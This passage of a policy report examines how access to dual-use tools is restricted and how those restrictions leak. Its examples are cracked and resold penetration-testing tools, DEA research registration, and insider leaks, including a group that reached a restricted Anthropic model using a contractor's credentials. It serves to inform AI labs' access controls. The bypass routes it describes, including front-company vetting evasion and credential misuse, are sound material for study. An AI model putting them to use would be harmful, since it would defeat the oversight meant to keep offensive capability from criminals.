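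Cracking also makes it harder to trace a copy by its customer number. NCC Group's *Mining data from Cobalt Strike beacons* explains that pirated versions usually replace the number with a fixed value. A familiar pirate number suggests to defenders that the intruder isn't a legitimate tester, but it doesn't show which customer the copy came from. Numbers are also easy to forge, as *Rare Watermark Links Cobalt Strike 4.10 Team Servers to Ongoing Suspicious Activity* points out, so even a number that matches a real customer is weak evidence against that customer.

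Crackers need a copy of the tool, and people with legitimate access can supply one. MDSec, which sells a rival tool called Nighthawk, doesn't offer trial copies that run on a prospective buyer's own machines because it considers them one of the most likely sources of leaks. In the rare cases when a vetted buyer insists on trying Nighthawk first, MDSec gives the buyer access to a copy in its own isolated lab.

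The ransomware gang Conti got around the vetting by paying a legitimate company to secretly buy a Cobalt Strike license on its behalf. In February 2022, a Ukrainian researcher leaked almost two years of the gang's internal chats. Krebs on Security (2022) reports that Conti spent $60,000 and several months in 2021 getting a valid license. About half of the money appears to have paid for the license, and the other half went to the company.

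Fortra's screening could have worked as designed and still approved that sale, since the buyer was a real company. The vetting doubled the price and took months, but Conti evidently thought a valid license was worth having even when cracked copies were free. Conti took in at least $180 million that year, so the purchase came to about 0.03% of its revenue. Vetting of this kind may deter a small-time criminal, but the expense is minor for a rich one.

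### The campaign against unlicensed copies

By 2023, Microsoft had linked ransomware associated with cracked copies of a penetration-testing tool to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organizations in over 19 countries. Criminals had also used such copies to try to infect roughly 1.5 million devices in two years. Microsoft's *Inside the fight against hackers who disrupted hospitals and jeopardized lives* reports that intruders using a cracked copy took over more than 80% of the IT system of Ireland's public health service in a 2021 attack.

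On March 31, 2023, a federal court in New York authorized Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a threat-sharing group for health organizations, to disrupt the servers that criminals were using to run cracked copies, according to Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023). The companies then asked internet providers and national response teams to take those servers offline. They also made copyright claims, which were useful because people who steal software have signed no license agreement to enforce. Microsoft expected the criminals to try to rebuild.

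The National Crime Agency led a larger sweep, Operation Morpheus, in the last week of June 2024, after more than two and a half years of preparation with foreign police forces and private companies. The participants acted against 690 instances of illicit Cobalt Strike at 129 internet providers in 27 countries, and 593 of them (86%) were down by the end of the week. These figures count internet addresses, however, and a criminal who loses one server can rent another.

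In March 2025, Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reported that the number of unauthorized copies observed in the wild had fallen by 80% in two years. Fortra and its partners had also seized more than 200 malicious domains. The average time between detecting a malicious copy and taking it down had dropped to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

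Fortra produced the 80% figure itself and benefits if people believe it. The announcement doesn't give the starting number or the counting method. ITPro describes the figure as a fall in copies observed daily, which suggests a count of active servers rather than of all the copies criminals have stored. That count would also fall if criminals got better at hiding their servers.

The takedowns probably account for some of the decline, but Thomas noted in 2022, before the court action, that security products had concentrated on detecting Cobalt Strike and that it no longer worked as well for attackers.

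### Did attackers move to other tools?

Criminals could also use free tools that anyone can download without approval, such as Sliver, an open-source tool for the same kind of work. In *The Phantom Menace*, Gallagher compared attack tools using data from customers of the security company Sophos. In the spring of 2023, Sliver files had been detected more often than Cobalt Strike files for two months. The court order was only weeks old at that point, so the takedowns can't have caused most of the interest in Sliver. Meterpreter, part of the long-established Metasploit toolkit, was detected far more often than either.

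Bridewell's *2025 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) recorded increased adoption of Sliver and Brute Ratel, and some of Cobalt Strike's criminal users had probably moved to them. A complete switch to one replacement is less likely. Recorded Future's *2024 Malicious Infrastructure Report* (2025) found that Cobalt Strike was still the dominant offensive security tool in 2024, and Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* found the same for 2025.

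Fortra's and Recorded Future's findings can both be true, because Cobalt Strike could lose 80% of its use and stay in first place if it started far enough ahead. But then no single rival can now have more than a fifth of Cobalt Strike's original use, so any users who left must have spread out over several tools or stopped. This assumes that the two companies are counting roughly the same thing, which may be wrong.

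Attackers also combine tools. The DFIR Report's *Nitrogen Campaign Drops Sliver and Ends With BlackCat Ransomware* (2024) describes an intrusion from November 2023, eight months after the court order, in which the attackers loaded Sliver and Cobalt Strike onto the same computer. Losing either tool would have inconvenienced them but might not have stopped the attack.

Fortra's figure is therefore some evidence about the supply of one product, but very little about the number of attacks. Restricting a tool helps most when it is clearly better than the free alternatives, and AI labs face the same problem with open-weight models.

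### Brute Ratel

Brute Ratel went on sale in December 2020. Its developer, Chetan Nayak, had worked for the security companies Mandiant and CrowdStrike, and he designed it to get past endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches computers for suspicious behavior. iTnews' *Threat actors abuse penetration testing tool for attacks* reported 480 users across 350 customers in 2022, with licenses at $2,500 each.

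Brute Ratel leaked despite having few customers. In May 2022 somebody uploaded a malicious file to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products at once. Unit 42's *When Pentest Tools Go Brutal* found that the file contained Brute Ratel and that none of the 56 products had flagged it. Nayak, the tool's developer, blamed a disgruntled employee for leaking the license. Ankura (2022) reports that the license was revoked soon afterwards, and that buyers had to pass a manual check by supplying an email address at a valid business domain.

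Fake companies could pass the buyer check. Conti's earlier intermediary was a real business, but former Conti members were later setting up phony US companies to buy Brute Ratel licenses, Vitali Kremez, head of the intelligence firm AdvIntel, said in SC Media's *Novel threat simulation tool increasingly exploited by hackers*.

Nayak could respond to misuse by revoking licenses until September 2022, when a complete copy of Brute Ratel version 1.2.2 appeared on VirusTotal. Nayak said a Russian-speaking group called Molecules had cracked it. The cracked version ran without an activation key and soon spread across the main criminal forums. Nayak accused MDSec, his competitor, of leaking the file. In *Brute Ratel cracked and shared across the Cybercriminal Underground*, BushidoToken (2022) calls the accusation unfounded and disproven and says nobody knows who uploaded the file.

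Brute Ratel did not become the next Cobalt Strike at the time, although many people had expected it to. Between September 2022 and March 2023, Gallagher found fewer than 20 detections of Brute Ratel among Sophos customers, excluding tests, compared with thousands for Cobalt Strike. These figures cover only Sophos customers' computers, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it.

Gallagher offers several possible reasons. The upload gave the tool to criminals but also to security companies, which quickly improved their detection of it. Cracked copies of Cobalt Strike were free and familiar, and some criminals disliked Brute Ratel's interface. Nayak's efforts to protect later versions may also have worked. Black-market prices support the last explanation. Sellers were asking $4,000 for a recent version, $1,000 more than Nayak charged, which they could hardly have done if free copies had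 been easy to find.

A leak of one version doesn't always ruin the controls on the next, but attackers can still use the leaked version. The DFIR Report's *From a Single Click* (2025) describes intruders who used Brute Ratel, Cobalt Strike and other malware to keep access to a network for nearly two months.

### Shellter Elite

Shellter Elite is a wrapper that hides another program inside a legitimate-looking file so that antivirus and EDR products miss it. Red teams use it to get their test software past a client's defenses. Its developer, the Shellter Project, limits sales by geography and investigates buyers. The developer says these controls had prevented any misuse since it launched an earlier edition in February 2023.

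The Shellter Project released version 11.0 of its penetration-testing tool on April 16, 2025. Before the end of the month, criminals were using it to deliver infostealers, which collect passwords and other valuable data from infected computers. Some campaigns targeted YouTube creators with fake sponsorship offers, and others went after gamers looking for cheats. The Shellter Project later said that a company that had recently bought licenses had leaked its copy.

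Elastic Security Labs' *Taking SHELLTER* found that every sample it listed had the same license expiry time on April 17, 2026, down to the fraction of a second. If Shellter generates a separate time for each license, all the samples came from one copy. Assuming a one-year license, the customer got it on April 17, 2025, the day after the release. The earliest sample dates from ten days later, and a seller advertised version 11.0 on a criminal forum in mid-May.

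When the license expires, the main functions of files made with it also stop working. The leaked copy should therefore have become useless in April 2026, unless somebody cracked it. This is better than no limit, but it still gave criminals almost a year to use the copy.

Elastic published its findings in early July without first telling the Shellter Project, and the two argued publicly about the delay. Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Team Tool Developer Shellter Admits ‘Misuse’ by Adversaries* quotes Shellter's complaint that Elastic had known "for several months" and chosen publicity over public safety. Only an unrelated personal delay kept the vendor from sending the same customer a new version that was even better at avoiding detection.

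Elastic replied that it first noticed suspicious activity on June 18 and published within two weeks of establishing that Shellter was involved. The Hacker News' *Hackers Use Leaked Shellter Tool* (2025) includes its full statement. The claim of "several months" is hard to believe, because version 11.0 had been out for less than three months when the report appeared and the earliest sample was about nine weeks old.

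The Shellter Project had a better argument about the final two weeks. Once Elastic had identified the product, it could have contacted the vendor privately, allowing it to identify the customer and cancel the update without delaying publication. The vendor later narrowed its complaint to roughly this, saying it did not object to the publication but that Elastic "could have informed us earlier".

The Shellter Project used Elastic's samples to identify the customer. It had vetted the buyer and put an expiry date in the software, but neither measure revealed the problem. The customer had passed on a working copy, and the vendor acknowledged that its copy protection hadn't failed, though it still planned to strengthen it.

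### A copied program and a hosted model

Cobalt Strike, Brute Ratel and Shellter Elite all run on the customer's machines, whereas AI labs normally host their safety-relaxed models themselves. MDSec's supervised lab for Nighthawk trials is an early version of hosted access. Hosting avoids some but not all of the problems that vendors have had when their software was copied.

| Problem | Copied program | Hosted model |
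|---|---|---|
| Somebody removes the license check | The altered copy runs for anyone, with no expiry date | The customer has no copy to alter; a thief would have to steal the model itself |
| A customer passes on access | The vendor may learn of it only from an outside researcher | The lab may notice unusual requests, if it can see them, and can close the account |
| A front company passes vetting | The criminals keep a working tool at least until the license expires | The criminals lose the model once the lab finds out |
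| Criminals have already produced attack files or exploits | The vendor can't recall them | The lab can't recall them |

Hosting a model does not improve the vetting of customers. The company that bought Cobalt Strike for Conti could have applied to an AI lab in the same way, with real staff and a real business address, and then submitted the gang's requests without sharing a password. Criminal sellers already offer access to Cobalt Strike and Brute Ratel as a paid service, so they know how to share one license among many users.

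Closing an account also helps less the longer it takes. An exploit for a single flaw becomes much less useful as the owners of vulnerable systems install the fix. But a model can also write complete attack tools, and a saved tool is something like a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike, with no expiry date or customer number to remove. Criminals used the leaked copy of Shellter for about nine weeks before its vendor found out. If a lab took that long to notice a bad licensee, the licensee could keep nine weeks of saved work even if the lab then cut off the model within minutes.

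## How does the United States license research on controlled substances?

For research on the most tightly restricted drugs, the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) approves a named researcher to do a specific study, at a specific place, with a specific amount of the drug. This is stricter than the approach of a vendor of penetration-testing tools, which approves a buyer and then mostly lets the buyer choose the work.

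US law sorts controlled drugs into five schedules. Schedule I is the strictest and covers drugs such as heroin and LSD, which the government considers open to abuse and without an accepted medical use. A doctor registered to prescribe drugs in the other schedules can generally do research with them under the same registration, but research on a Schedule I drug requires a separate registration.

### From application to approval

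A university pharmacologist who wants to give LSD to rats applies online with DEA's Form 225 and pays $296 for a one-year registration, according to the July 2026 text of eCFR's *Registration of Manufacturers, Distributors, and Dispensers of Controlled Substances*. The work can't start until DEA issues a certificate.

The application must include a research protocol. eCFR's *Research protocols* lists the required contents, which include the researcher's qualifications and publications, the study's purpose and duration, the number and species of the animals, the doses, the amount of the drug, and where and how it will be stored. The university must also approve the work. A pharmacologist who plans to make the LSD instead of buying it must state how much will be made and where the ingredients will come from.

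The DEA has 7 days to forward the application to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). HHS then has 21 days to decide whether the researcher is competent and the study has scientific merit. The FDA, the part of HHS that regulates medicines, has specialist staff for these reviews. If HHS is satisfied, the DEA has 10 days to issue the certificate unless it finds a legal ground to refuse.

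The deadlines add up to 38 days. For a study on people, the researcher files an investigational drug application with the FDA instead of the protocol, and HHS gets 30 days, which brings the total to 47 days. The process can take longer, because HHS can return a defective protocol for correction before considering it, and an agency that misses a deadline only has to tell the applicant in writing.

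Approval covers only the study described in the protocol. If the pharmacologist later wants to go beyond it, they must submit a supplement, which goes through the same review. To get more LSD for the same study, the pharmacologist writes to the DEA by registered mail. Once the receipt comes back, the pharmacologist may buy the extra drug, but the FDA must agree before it is used in the study.

Some states add their own review. In California, a panel under the Attorney General's *Expedited Review* procedure can approve, without waiting for a scheduled meeting, qualifying studies that administer Schedule I or II drugs. DEA may also inspect the laboratory before or after approving the application.

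### Storage, inventories and losses

The pharmacologist must keep the LSD in a "securely locked, substantially constructed cabinet". A few extremely potent drugs, such as carfentanil, need a safe or a steel cabinet built to a government security standard. The pharmacologist may not let an employee handle the drugs if the employee has been convicted of a drug felony, been refused a DEA registration, had one revoked, or surrendered one for cause.

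People who handle Schedule I drugs must also count their stock every two years, according to PolicyRisk's *DEA Schedules Four Ridiculous Synthetic Drug Names in Schedule I*. The article summarizes a rule, DEA (2026), that permanently added four synthetic drugs to the schedule from May 1 and applies the controls to researchers as well as manufacturers and distributors.

Anyone who discovers a theft or a significant loss has one business day to notify the local DEA office in writing and 45 days to file a full report. Whether a loss is significant depends on the amount, the drug's appeal to diverters, whether particular people had access to it, and any pattern over time. A few milligrams missing every month could therefore be more significant than one broken vial.

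The one-day limit for reporting a theft starts when the laboratory discovers it, so a laboratory that rarely checks its cabinet can comply and still report a theft many months after it happened.

### Two ways to lose a registration

DEA's *Administrative Actions* lists five grounds for suspending or revoking a registration: a materially false application, a drug felony conviction, the loss of a state license, exclusion from Medicare or a state health program, and any act that makes the registration "inconsistent with the public interest". The last ground is broad enough to cover most kinds of diversion.

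DEA normally starts with an order to show cause, which states the alleged facts and calls on the registrant to explain why it should keep its registration. The registrant has 30 days to ask for a hearing and answer each allegation, and any it doesn't deny counts as admitted. It can also propose a plan to correct the problem. At the hearing, DEA must prove its case to an administrative law judge, who recommends a decision to the head of the agency.

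The registrant can keep working with the drugs in the meantime. But if DEA finds an imminent danger to public health or safety, it can suspend the registration when it serves the order. The registrant must then stop immediately and either surrender its drugs or put them under seal, and the hearing comes afterwards. The suspension lasts through any court review unless DEA or a court lifts it first. DEA can limit either kind of action to a single drug.

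These rules give a registrant much more protection than a customer gets from an AI lab that can withdraw access under its own policies, but the process takes time. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019) found that, from fiscal year 2010 through 2017, the head of DEA took an average of 302 days to decide a show-cause case after receiving the judge's recommendation. The average fell from 440 days in 2011 to 103 in 2017, though the 2017 figure covers only four cases.

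Revocation can also be short-lived, because a former registrant may apply again the next day. In one case, a doctor who had lost a registration for serious misconduct moved to another state and got a new registration from a different DEA office, over the objections of the office that had handled the revocation. A DEA lawyer called that approval "a terrible mistake". The DEA has 1.7 million registrants, and its offices need to share what they know about the bad ones. An AI lab with several sales teams needs to do the same with its customers.

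### Did the 2016 definition stop emergency suspensions?

Before 2016, the law let DEA suspend a registration for "imminent danger" but did not define the phrase (Justia, *2015 US Code*, 2015). In April 2016, Congress defined it to require that the registrant has failed in its legal duties and that, without an immediate suspension, there is "a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat" of death, serious injury or drug abuse (Justia, *2018 US Code*, 2018).

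The new wording set a higher standard of proof, but judging by the Inspector General's counts, that change does not explain the collapse in emergency suspensions.

| Fiscal year | Immediate suspension orders | Orders to show cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 24 | 50 |
| 2009 | 28 | 74 |
| 2010 | 38 | 65 |
| 2011 | 59 | 65 |
| 2012 | 45 | 55 |
| 2013 | 14 | 43 |
| 2014 | 8 | 32 |
| 2015 | 5 | 62 |
| 2016 | 10 | 56 |
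| 2017 | 6 | 79 |

Immediate suspensions had fallen by more than 90% from their peak before Congress changed the law. Part of the peak came from two campaigns against clinics and pharmacies in Florida, where DEA issued 65 of its 142 suspensions from 2010 through 2012. Outside Florida, suspensions also fell steeply, from an average of about 26 a year in those three years to about 8 a year in the next five.

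DEA staff gave several other reasons for the slowdown in suspension orders. In February 2012 a federal judge temporarily blocked the suspension of Cardinal Health, a large drug distributor, because DEA's first filing didn't show why the threat was imminent. The judge let the suspension go ahead that month after seeing more evidence, but one DEA manager said the agency's use of the orders slowed after that. DEA also turned to cases against distributors and pharmacies, which were more complicated than cases against individual doctors.

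Relations between DEA's investigators and its lawyers were also poor. In March 2015 investigators asked for the immediate suspension of a California doctor who was giving addicted patients opioids in exchange for sex. They had photographs and text messages, but the lawyers wanted the prescriptions and patient files, which the investigators hadn't supplied, and no suspension followed. Prosecutors later indicted the doctor, who went to prison. DEA didn't issue an order to show cause until September 2016, 18 months after the request.

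The 2016 definition may still have made some cases harder. A former acting head of DEA told the Inspector General that alleged harm from a year before investigators brought the case could no longer meet the standard, so they would have to use the slower procedure. The review concluded that it was too early to measure the law's effect, and the counts of 5 in 2015 and 6 in 2017 are too close to show whether it had one.

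### What is known about diversion by researchers?

There is little evidence on diversion among registered researchers. The Inspector General's review examined manufacturers, distributors, doctors and pharmacies, and gives no diversion rate for researchers.

The DEA published about 50 decisions on individual registrants and applicants between July and early December 2026. Nearly all of them name health workers, pharmacies or clinics, and one names Medpharm Research. This is weak evidence that researchers behave well, because they are probably a small share of all registrants, a doctor on the list may also do research, and a company's name doesn't show whether its case involved diversion.

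There is reason to expect less diversion from research, since the protocol limits how much of the drug a laboratory may hold, and the amounts are usually far too small to supply a market. However, DEA's 2017 manual required periodic visits to manufacturers, distributors, importers, exporters and treatment programs, and the Inspector General's list of those visits doesn't include researchers. If few cases are known, that could be because scientists are careful or because checks are infrequent.

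Researcher registration is a useful model for writing a narrow license, but it isn't proof that narrow licenses prevent diversion.

### Why shipment records did not stop opioid diversion

Much more is known about prescription opioids, which passed through the same agency's licensing system in very large quantities. Since the late 1970s, drug manufacturers and distributors have had to report their transactions to a DEA database, the Automated Reports and Consolidated Orders System (ARCOS). It covers all Schedule I and II drugs and some others. About 1,100 companies reported to it in 2017.

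The records didn't prevent millions of pills from reaching the illegal market. In December 2018 the majority staff of a House committee found that distributors had failed to question suspicious orders from pharmacies in rural West Virginia and that DEA had not properly used its database, according to the Bangor Daily News (2018). The newspaper's account suggests that agents could have followed the shipments in real time.

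That seems to overstate how useful the database was. Some companies reported monthly and others quarterly. The Inspector General found that DEA often waited a year for complete records, so agents couldn't expect to identify a problem that emerged in 2018 until 2019. The database also left out several opioids, including tramadol, and the sedatives that many people took with opioids.

Late data can't be the main excuse, though, because the crisis went on for more than a decade. DEA itself sets the yearly limit on how much manufacturers may produce of each drug, and its 2013 limit for oxycodone was more than four times its 2002 limit. It made no large cut until 2017.

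Distributors also had to report suspicious orders, meaning orders of unusual size, frequency or pattern. DEA set up a second database for these reports in 2008. By August 2017, the database held reports from only 8 of the roughly 1,400 companies required to report. The others had sent their reports to local DEA offices, as the rules required. When the Inspector General's staff asked for them, the offices couldn't find them. Local staff didn't get access to the database until 2017.

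Investigators who did spot a problem had little time to pursue it, because headquarters judged local offices on whether they completed a fixed schedule of inspections. One office ran an operation outside the schedule against pharmacies dispensing large numbers of pills. It secured 134 voluntary surrenders of registrations and issued 24 orders to show cause. The manager felt the office's leaders just wanted the scheduled inspections done. DEA gave its offices more freedom in September 2018.

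An AI lab could easily repeat this failure. It might store every prompt from its licensees and still fail to stop misuse if nobody has both the time to read the alerts and the authority to close accounts.

### What the controls cost research

Cannabis is a clear example of the harm a licensing bottleneck can do. For decades, researchers had only one approved domestic source of the plant, a center at the University of Mississippi that grew it under a federal contract. If its product didn't suit a study, the researcher had no other approved American grower to turn to.

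In 2016 DEA invited other growers to apply. By June 2019 it had processed none of the applications, and one applicant, the Scottsdale Research Institute, had gone to court to force a decision. DEA then began writing new rules, which it finished in December 2020. The institute and the Mississippi center both appear in DEA's notices for October 2026.

The law did not limit the number of growers to one, but the agency didn't answer other applicants. A licensing system can exclude people this way without ever refusing them. A refusal would at least have given the institute reasons to contest and a right to a hearing.

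Since then the government has treated some cannabis applicants more generously. A rule from April 2026 created a fast route for companies with state medical marijuana licenses, and those that applied within 60 days could operate while DEA considered the application. The pharmacologist with the rats cannot start work while an application is pending. Under the statute, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, cannabis researchers also have a separate procedure that lets them change an approved protocol without telling DEA in some cases.

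How much other research the controls prevent is harder to measure, because a scientist who sees the paperwork and picks a different drug doesn't show up in a count of rejected applications. Congress evidently thought the burden was too high, because it set out to reduce it in 2025.

### What the HALT Fentanyl Act simplified

President Trump signed the HALT Fentanyl Act on July 16, 2025 (Sze and Townsley, *HALT Fentanyl Act*, 2025). The law permanently placed a whole class of fentanyl-like substances in Schedule I. That alone would have made many more chemicals subject to the research procedure, so Congress also simplified the procedure. BrainFutures' guide for researchers, *The HALT Fentanyl Act* (2026), lists five changes to the rules for research.

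Studies that another part of the government has already examined can take a shorter route. Under Congress' *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), a study qualifies if it has an FDA investigational drug application, or if HHS, the Defense Department or the Department of Veterans Affairs conducts or funds it. The researcher sends DEA a notice with the name and amount of the drug, the grant or application number, and proof of state permission. A researcher who already has a Schedule I or II research registration may start 30 days after sending the notice. For anyone else, DEA has 45 days to grant the registration or issue an order to show cause.

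The new procedure mainly helps existing registrants, who can begin a study if they have received no answer after 30 days. Previously, a missed deadline only entitled the researcher to a letter. The official time limits have changed little. They used to total 38 days for an animal study, and are now 30 days for existing registrants and 45 for new applicants.

The other changes remove repeated steps:

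- Colleagues at the same institution can work under one researcher's registration. That researcher must name them and accept responsibility for what they do with the drug, including the risk of losing the registration over it.
- One registration can cover several sites in the same city or county, if the same institution controls them.
- A researcher who adds a second drug from the same schedule, or a less strict one, doesn't need a new inspection.
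- A researcher can make small quantities of the drug for a study without a manufacturer's registration.
- When the government adds a drug to Schedule I, a scientist already studying it can continue, provided the scientist has a Schedule I research registration and applies within 90 days.

The rule about colleagues would suit an AI access program. It lets a team add members without a full application for each one, and it gives one person a strong reason to pay attention to the rest.

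The law gave the Attorney General six months, until January 16, 2026, to issue rules for these changes. SSDP's *One Year After the HALT Fentanyl Act, Scientists Are Still Waiting* (2026) reported that no rules had appeared a year after the signing and that the new routes existed "largely on paper". SSDP campaigns for drug policy reform, but DEA's own list of rules supports its claim that the rules are missing. None of the entries from July to December 4, 2026 carries out the research changes.

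The statute doesn't clearly require researchers to wait for those rules before using the 30-day route. But a university lawyer might hesitate to rely on that route while the published regulations still describe the old procedure, because a mistake could mean handling an illegal drug without permission.

### Drugs can be counted

Most of DEA's safeguards depend on drugs being physical. If the pharmacologist buys 100 milligrams of LSD and the rats get 60, the cabinet should hold 40. An inspector can weigh what is there, and a shortfall is evidence of theft, waste or bad records.

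This kind of accounting doesn't work for a model's answers, because a licensee who gives a criminal a copy of an exploit still has the original, and an inventory would find nothing missing. Limiting quantity also helps less, because one exploit can be used in any number of attacks, while a gram of a drug can be used only once. And DEA can take a suspended registrant's stock, but a lab that suspends a licensee can't take back the exploits the licensee has saved.

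Loss reporting would only partly work for licensed AI models. A security team can discover a stolen password or an unfamiliar login and report it within a day, but it may never learn that an employee kept a copy of an exploit.

DEA doesn't see what happens in the pharmacologist's laboratory between visits. An AI lab has an advantage here if it hosts its model and keeps the records, because it can then check requests against the work it approved.

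## How has access given to trusted defenders leaked?

An unapproved group reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview for two weeks in April 2026 before the press found out. Hosting a model lets a lab check what approved users do with it, but it did not keep this group out. AI access programs are new, so older leaks are also useful evidence. They involve the manager of an exploit company, three people who worked for victims of ransomware, and perhaps a security vendor that got early warnings from Microsoft. In each case, an employer or vendor already trusted them.

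### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced its Mythos model and Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter. The group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. The demonstration is the best evidence that the access was real.

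The forum was a Discord channel where people gathered information about unreleased AI models. The group guessed where Anthropic had put the model and got in with a contractor's access. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the guess drew on information from an earlier data leak at Mercor, an AI training startup. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the group used the credentials of a member who worked as a contractor for Anthropic.

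The contractor's access was probably the more serious failure, because knowing where a model is hosted shouldn't be enough to use it. The Next Web mainly emphasizes the guess about where the model was hosted. The reports don't establish whether Anthropic had approved the contractor to use Mythos Preview.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and that it had no evidence that the access affected its core systems or extended beyond that vendor's environment. The statement is broadly consistent with the contractor story, but doesn't confirm how many people were involved, when the access began or what they did with the model.

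The group reportedly avoided cyberattacks, stuck to harmless tasks and described its motive as curiosity. This account may be true, but it seems to come from the group or somebody close to it, and they had an obvious reason to play down the damage. Anthropic could check it against usage records if the vendor's environment kept any.

The group still had access when Bloomberg published, so its use lasted at least two weeks. The April reports don't cover how the access ended or what Anthropic's investigation found, and an official account of the outcome is hard to find.

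David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people probably had access across the approved companies. That number is plausible, since even under Anthropic's later cap of 25 people per organization for its highest tier, 50 organizations could have had 1,250 users. But such a cap wouldn't have stopped this group, because the contractor worked for Anthropic, not a licensee.

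Lindner also said that if a random online group had got in, China must have done so already. That is a guess, because this group had a member with inside access, and the incident provides no evidence about whether a foreign intelligence service also had someone with inside access.

### Peter Williams and Trenchant

Peter Williams was the general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the US defense contractor L3Harris that develops exploits. Trenchant's products were meant only for the US government and selected allies. Over three years from 2022, Williams stole eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. Court documents suggest that the broker was Operation Zero, according to SecurityWeek.

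The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* reports that Williams signed several written contracts with the broker, which paid him for each initial sale and then periodically for follow-on support. He sent the components by encrypted means and took payment in cryptocurrency.

Williams charged up to $4 million, according to a US attorney, but Lawfare reports that he netted $1.3 million. The judge ordered him to forfeit that same amount, along with a house, watches and jewelry. His employer lost $35 million, almost nine times the highest estimate of what he charged.

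Williams pleaded guilty on October 29, 2025, to two counts of stealing trade secrets. On February 24, 2026, the judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and three years of supervised release. The US Treasury sanctioned the broker the same day, as CyberScoop reported.

The Justice Department did not explain in its sentencing announcement how investigators caught Williams. SecurityWeek reports that Williams blamed a Trenchant developer for leaking Chrome browser exploits and fired him, although the developer worked on iOS, Apple's phone software. If that is right, somebody suspected a leak while Williams was still senior enough to blame someone else for it.

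Better vetting probably would not have kept Williams out. He had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency from about 2007 until the mid-2010s and then rose to run Trenchant, an exploit company. If Trenchant had applied to an AI access program, he might well have vouched for the team. A lab that relies on a licensee's managers to report misuse needs another way to learn of it when a manager is responsible.

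### The incident responders who carried out ransomware attacks

Ryan Goldberg managed incident response at the security company Sygnia. Kevin Martin and Angelo Martino worked at DigitalMint, where they negotiated with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims. In 2023 the three carried out ransomware attacks of their own, using the BlackCat variant and giving its operators a share of the proceeds.

Security Affairs' *Two US cybersecurity experts sentenced in ransomware case, third awaits July ruling* lists five American targets between May and November 2023. The attackers demanded about $10 million from a medical device company, $5 million from a doctor's office, $1 million from an engineering company, $300,000 from a drone manufacturer and an unspecified amount from a pharmaceutical firm. The medical device company paid about $1.27 million, and the others paid nothing.

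In a second scheme, BlackCat's operators paid Martino from April 2023 for confidential information about five of his employer's clients, including how they planned to negotiate, according to the Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*. Such information can help a gang hold out for the most a victim is prepared to pay.

The second scheme was probably more profitable. Law enforcement seized $10 million in assets from Martino, including cryptocurrency, a food truck and a fishing boat. A third of the only ransom from the first scheme would have been at most about $420,000, before deducting BlackCat's share. A rise in the cryptocurrency's value could explain some of the difference, but most of it presumably came from selling out his clients.

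Goldberg and Martin each got four years in prison on May 1, 2026, and Martino got 70 months that July. When the Justice Department announced Martino's sentence, it did not explain how investigators had identified the three. DigitalMint denied any misconduct of its own, fired the two defendants it employed and cooperated with the authorities.

The lower tiers at both AI companies cover incident response and have lighter entry conditions. All three men could have applied without lying about their jobs. Both companies prohibit extortion, so either would have had grounds to act if it saw one of the men preparing an attack. But no restriction on a model could have stopped Martino from telling a gang what a client would pay.

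### Microsoft's early warnings to security vendors

The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) gives security companies details of flaws in Microsoft's products before the public gets them, so that the companies can prepare protections for their customers. The same details would help an attacker, because most of Microsoft's customers haven't yet patched the flaws.

Microsoft has expelled or restricted Chinese members twice. In 2012 it expelled Hangzhou DPTech Technologies for breaking its confidentiality agreement. In 2025 it restricted a group of members after a wave of attacks on SharePoint, its software for sharing documents inside organizations. TechRadar's *Microsoft restricts access to its cyber early warning systems* reports that the attackers targeted as many as 400 organizations. FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025) reports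 that dozens of government agencies and corporations had recently been victims.

The suspicion of a leak is based mainly on timing. Microsoft notified members about the SharePoint flaws on June 24, July 3 and July 7, 2025, and first observed attempts to exploit them on July 7, according to teiss' *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*. Some experts thought a rogue member was the most likely explanation. Beijing denied any involvement in the attacks.

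A member who misused the first notice would have had 13 days to prepare, long enough to make a leak credible. But somebody outside the program could have found the same flaws independently. The attacks may also have started before Microsoft noticed them, and if they started before June 24, a leak from the program couldn't have caused them.

Microsoft investigated a possible leak and changed the rules in July, as Claims Journal (2025) reported the following month. The limits apply to members in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", including China, which had about a dozen companies in the program. These members no longer receive proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates how to trigger a flaw. Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here* explains that they now get a general written description at the same time as the patch, so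 they have lost their head start.

The new rule depends on the law a member is subject to, and Microsoft doesn't have to prove that the member leaked anything. This is hard on honest Chinese vendors, whose customers may now wait longer for protection, but it addresses a problem that the membership contract can't solve. Microsoft says it removes members who violate the contract, which bans them from taking part in attacks. But a company can obey that ban, report a flaw to its government because the law requires it, and have no control over what the government does next.

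An AI lab has the same problem with licensees in such countries. If a relaxed model finds an unknown flaw for one of them, the licensee may have to break either its agreement with the lab or its own country's law. A lab should ask about these legal duties before approving a licensee, since the licensee may not see complying with them as a leak.

### The Cathedral intrusion

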